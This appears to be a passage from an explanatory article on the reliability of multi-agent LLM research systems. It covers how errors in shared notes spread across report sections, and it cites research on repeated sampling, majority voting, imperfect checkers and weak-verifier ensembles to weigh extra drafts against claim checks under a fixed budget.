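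An AI-Q research note about the accounting firm PwC contained a typical mistake in combining sources. The note cited a press release for the claim that PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release supported the billion-dollar figure, but the percentage came from documents the note didn't cite.

These rates are approximate because a model labelled the sentences. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 76% of the time.

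Hirsch and colleagues then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to where each fault began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the main agent and 14.8% with the research notes. This may understate how many faults the main agent inherited, because the search stopped at the first agent found to have made a mistake. If a note contained an invented number and the main agent then dropped its citation, the fault was attributed only to the main agent.

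Some of these faults exist only because the systems split the work. About 70% of the faults that began with AI-Q's main agent were citation mistakes, such as omitting a source listed in the research note. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited a note's internal number instead of a web page, so readers could not open the source.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. In one, they replaced the research notes with the original extracts from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they told the main agent not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%, while the reports' overall quality score barely changed. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Replacing the notes also raised citation precision, which measures whether the citations are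 relevant, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

### How one bad note reaches five sections

Suppose the main trial of the drug reported dizziness in 21 of 1,000 patients, and the call that took notes on it wrote "21%" instead of 2.1%. The software gives this note to five calls, which write separate sections:

- The section on side effects states that one patient in five becomes dizzy.
- The section on older patients warns of frequent falls.
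- The section on daily life advises patients not to drive.
- The section comparing treatments ranks the drug below a rival that causes dizziness in 6% of patients.
- The summary recommends the rival.

All five calls followed the software's instructions, but their sections all repeat the same error from the note. Because the sections agree with one another and with the note, neither a search for contradictions nor a comparison with the note would find the error. Only a comparison with the trial report would reveal it.

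Sharing the note is sometimes at least as good as having each call read the trial itself. Suppose each call has an independent 2% chance of misreading the figure.

| | Each section's writer reads the trial | All five use one note |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong sections | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one section is wrong | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | about 3 in a billion | 2% |

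With a shared note, the report is more likely to be free of this error. But if the error does occur, it appears in every section, so no section contradicts it. With separate readings, a wrong figure would almost always conflict with a right one elsewhere in the report.

The committee could get most of both benefits by repeating the reading before sharing the note. If the software reads the figure until one answer leads by two votes, the chance of a wrong note falls from one in 50 to about one in 2,400, and this takes 2.1 readings on average. Repeating the reading only protects against random slips. If the trial's table is laid out so that most calls read the wrong column, the software needs a different source, such as the drug's label.

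Omissions spread in the same way. If the note leaves out that the trial excluded people over 75, all five sections may apply the trial's results to them. If the plan has no section on overdoses, later calls are unlikely to write one. Requesting three drafts of every section won't help if all three use the same plan and notes, because the drafts can differ only in how they use that material.

Attaching the original passage to each note gives later calls a chance to catch the mistake. A call given "21 of 1,000 patients" next to "21%" can detect the conflict without the whole trial report. The passage has to include the conditions on the result, or the exclusion of people over 75 will still be missing from all five sections.

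## With a fixed budget, do more drafts or more checks buy more accuracy?

Suppose the hospital committee's software has written one draft of the drug report and has 100 calls left. It could write more drafts, check the claims in the first, or do both. Most of the evidence on how to use extra calls comes from tasks with short answers, where the model often produces a right answer but the software fails to pick it.

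### Producing a right answer and picking it

If each sample is right with probability p, at least one of N independent samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a question that the model gets right only 1% of the time, that probability is 63% with 100 samples and over 99.99% with 1,000. But a majority vote over many samples would pick the right answer only if every wrong answer were even rarer.

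In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both curves. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. They then tried three ways to pick an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The last column shows the method that improved most.

| Samples per problem | At least one is right | Software picks a right answer |
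|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

The extra 9,900 samples per problem raised the accuracy of the final answers by less than one percentage point. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems with the right final answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better checker would have had valid solutions to select.

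Repeated sampling looks much better when software can test each attempt. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Five attempts per bug with this model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. However, the same tests picked the successful attempts and scored them, so these figures assume an oracle selector, which always picks a successful attempt if there is one. A developer with a new bug would need equally good tests before starting.

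### Why votes can first help and then hurt

Voting can lower accuracy after a certain number of calls. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a mix of easy and hard questions.

Take yes/no questions and an odd number of votes, K. Two more votes change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote and both new votes go to the losing side. If each vote is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right changes by:

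C(K, M) × (p(1 − p))^M × (2p − 1), where M = (K + 1)/2

C(K, M) is the number of ways to choose M votes out of K. The change is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. Its size shrinks faster as K grows when p is far from one half, because close votes become rarer.

Suppose 60% of questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4. Going from one vote to three raises overall accuracy by 5.4 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 1.9 on the hard ones. Going from five votes to seven adds only 0.9 points on the easy questions and subtracts 1.1 on the hard ones.

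| Votes per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 25 | 101 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 66% | 61% | 60% |

Let a be the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of a right vote on easy and hard questions. For a curve that rises and then falls, Chen, Davis and colleagues give the best number of votes as:

K* = 2 × ln[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

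Here K* is 5.2, so five votes are best. The paper's theorem reverses one condition for this shape, but its lemma produces the curve above. Other mixes produce different shapes. If the model is right 65% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, accuracy can fall and then rise as votes are added.

Chen, Davis and colleagues also found in practice that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls per claim from 2 to 1,000. They had GPT-3.5 fact-check 500 claims by choosing among four verdicts. On one hard claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was almost certain to be wrong. Accuracy still eventually fell when the model first discarded answers it judged incorrect.

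GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the best number of votes depends on the questions. A drug report probably contains both easy and hard claims, so extra votes would help with some and hurt with others.

### Why an imperfect checker sets a limit

Instead of voting, software can keep sampling answers until a checker accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that if the checker accepts some wrong answers, it limits accuracy at any budget.

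Suppose a sample is right with probability r. The checker accepts a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability f, so its two error rates are 1 − c and f. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

c × r / (c × r + f × (1 − r))

This formula doesn't include the number of samples. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but on a given question they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

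Stroebl and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming problems. They classed 58% of the problems as easy (r = 0.87) and 42% as hard (r = 0.13). The checker was a set of tests that accepted every right program (c = 1) and a quarter of the wrong ones (f = 0.25). By the formula, 96% of accepted programs are right on easy problems but only 37% on hard ones. The table shows the calculated results as the limit on attempts rises.

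| Attempts allowed | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The second attempt adds more right programs than wrong ones, but every later attempt adds more wrong ones than right ones. By then the checker has accepted a program for nearly every easy problem, so the later attempts go to hard problems. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the software should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the software shouldn't use this model at all.

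A better checker raises the limit. If it accepted only an eighth of wrong programs, unlimited attempts would reach 80% instead of 72%. Rejecting correct programs matters less. If the checker rejected a fifth of them, the limit would fall to 69%. If the checker never accepted a wrong program, rejecting correct ones would only require extra attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this with at least 200 samples per problem for each model, using a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. Weaker models' accepted programs were also wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts.

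The exact numbers apply only to code, and for some models the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. But the formula applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers. If the committee's software rewrites a paragraph on liver injury until a checker accepts it, a paragraph accepted on the eighth attempt deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first.

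### Combining many weak checkers

If one checker accepts too many wrong answers, several together might accept fewer. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes many answers to each question, and every checker scores every answer.
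2. The software turns each score into "accept" or "reject" and drops checkers that accept or reject too often to be informative. It sets the thresholds using right answers for 1% of the questions.
3. It estimates how reliable each checker is from how often pairs of checkers agree.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is right and picks the highest.

Step 3 works without a full answer key because agreement depends on reliability. Let π be the share of answers that are right. Checker i accepts a right answer with probability a_i and a wrong one with probability b_i. If the checkers err independently, two of them both accept an answer with probability:

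π × a_i × a_j + (1 − π) × b_i × b_j

The software measures how often each pair accepts the same answer, then finds the values of a and b that best reproduce those rates. This resembles the Dawid-Skene method for weighting voters, but here each vote is on whether an answer is right.

Weaver recovered much of the accuracy that voting had missed. According to Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, in *Weaver*, a summary of the research, Llama 3.3 70B answered the science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times each, with these results:

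| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sample | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Weaver | 72.1% |
| Oracle selector | 82.8% |

Guessing can inflate the oracle selector's score here, as it can with the Colombian law questions. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher oracle score (95.2%) than the larger model, but its majority vote was right only 30.7% of the time.

Weaver needs checkers that make different mistakes. Individually, its checkers judged samples from GPQA Diamond with 43% to 62% accuracy. When at least 20 agreed, their joint verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly. But like the Dawid-Skene method, Weaver may give too much weight to checkers that agree because they make the same mistakes.

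Weaver also used more computation than majority voting in this comparison. Both methods used the same samples, but before dropping any checkers, Weaver runs 33 checkers on each of 100 samples, or 3,300 checks per question. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model, with 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation spent on checking by up to 99.97%. A committee checking drug claims would probably first have to run the full set of checkers on similar claims to train its own small model.

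### An agent that spends calls on checking

A research agent can also check its work while it searches. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) describes an agent, MiroThinker-1.7, and a version called H1 that adds two kinds of check.

The local check prompts the agent at individual steps to consider alternatives and gather feedback from its tools, instead of following the first path the model favours. The global check covers the whole line of reasoning. It organises the evidence found so far and, if that is insufficient, prompts the agent to fill the gaps or try again. When the budget runs out, the system picks the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence.

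| Test | MiroThinker-1.7 | H1 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches), 295 selected questions, local check only | 32.1 | 58.5 |
| BrowseComp, all questions | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.9 | 47.7 |
| Quality of 50 long reports | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Factuality of 50 long reports | 78.5 | 79.1 |

Only the first row measures the effect of a single kind of check, the local one. That check also reduced the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211, so the gain didn't come from longer searches. But MiroMind chose the questions in that row because MiroThinker-1.7 often failed on them, which favours any system that behaves differently. MiroMind credits the 14.2-point gain on all of BrowseComp to the local check in one paragraph and to the global check in another.

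None of these tests shows that checking is a better use of calls than sampling. The 88.2 on BrowseComp came from a setting labelled 64× compute. The default 16× setting scored 85.9, so four times as much computation added 2.3 points. A fair comparison would give MiroThinker-1.7 the same budget for repeated attempts and a vote.

H1's checks made almost no difference on long reports. The 0.6-point gain in factuality could easily be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks. The scoring may also be too coarse to detect an improvement, since the much smaller MiroThinker-1.7-mini scored 78.4 for factuality. H1 also chooses between whole lines of evidence, which may help less when a report has hundreds of separate claims. There was still room to improve, since ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research scored 85.5 for factuality.

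### Comparisons at equal cost

Few of these studies hold the total budget fixed. Brown and colleagues did when they compared model sizes using the same amount of computation. Many samples from Llama 3 8B were more likely to include a right answer to a mathematics problem than fewer samples from the 70B version, but the larger model was almost always better for competitive programming. Both results assume a selector that always picks a right answer if the samples include one. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate and voting using nine calls for each, but they didn't include a checker.

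*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a Google study, compared five arrangements, one with a single agent and four with several. It tested 260 configurations over six benchmarks, with standardised tools, prompts and computation. Extra agents helped on some tasks, but coordination that didn't suit the task lowered performance. More capable models scored higher on average under all five arrangements, so the budget could also go towards a better model.

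A better model may also change which methods are worth using. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, Jerge and Evans (2025) tested a few extra-call methods on a range of models and benchmarks. Methods that substantially improved weaker models often didn't make better ones more reliable. Many of the results above come from GPT-3.5 and Llama models, so they may not hold for better models.

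### A budget of 100 calls

The following example is illustrative, because nobody has measured all its inputs for a long report. The committee's first draft has 300 claims, of which 30 are false, and the software has 100 calls left. The example makes these assumptions:

- A further draft takes ten calls, one per chapter.
- A share s of the false claims are shared errors. Each shared error and each true claim has a 60% chance of appearing in each further draft. The other errors never recur.
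- The software matches claims perfectly at no cost and deletes any claim that no further draft repeats.
- A grounded check catches 80% of the false claims it examines, whether or not they are shared, and never rejects a true one.
- The software picks claims to check at random and corrects errors without adding new ones.

Ten more drafts would remove all the errors unique to one draft and almost none of the shared ones, leaving 30 × s errors. If each call checks one claim, 100 calls would check a third of the claims and catch 0.8 × 10 = 8 of the 30 errors, leaving 22 whatever the value of s.

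In a mixed plan, the software writes five drafts and then uses 50 calls to check claims that survive the comparison. Five drafts are enough to expose the idiosyncratic errors, and the software would wrongly delete only about three of the 270 true claims. The table shows the number of errors left, ignoring the 1% of shared errors that five drafts happen not to repeat.

| Share of errors that are shared (s) | Ten drafts | 100 checks, one claim per call | Mixed, one claim per call | 100 checks, three claims per call | Mixed, three claims per call |
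|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 22 | 5.1 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 12 | 22 | 10.3 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 24 | 22 | 20.7 | 6 | 14.2 |

When each call checks one claim, ten drafts beat checking unless more than 73% of the errors are shared. The mixed plan does slightly better than ten drafts in every row, because the last five drafts add almost nothing to the first five.

If one call can check three claims that cite the same source as accurately as it checks one, 100 calls cover the whole report. Checking alone then leaves six errors in every row. The mixed plan is best when few errors are shared, and checking alone is best when many are.

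Ten drafts remove a share 1 − s of the errors, where s is the share that remains. Checks remove a share d × e, where d is the chance that a check catches an error it examines and e is the share of all errors that lie in the claims the software can check within the budget. Checks are better when d × e is larger than 1 − s.

The committee can raise e without making more calls by choosing which claims to check. If it picked 100 claims that seemed risky, such as figures and statements about pregnancy, and these contained 20 of the 30 errors, the checks would catch 16 and leave 14. Checking would then leave fewer errors than ten drafts whenever more than 47% of the errors were shared.

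Some of the example's assumptions favour drafts, because in practice matching claims between drafts takes calls and is imperfect, and some idiosyncratic errors recur. Others favour checks, because a thorough check can take much more than one call and may reject true claims, as the earlier example of repeated checking showed. The example also counts only errors, so it leaves out the true facts missing from the first draft, which further drafts can supply but a check of existing claims cannot.

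Before choosing, the committee could estimate s by having the software write a few past reports again, using reports whose errors specialists have already found, and counting how many of the same errors recur. At ten calls per draft, testing five reports would take 50 calls.
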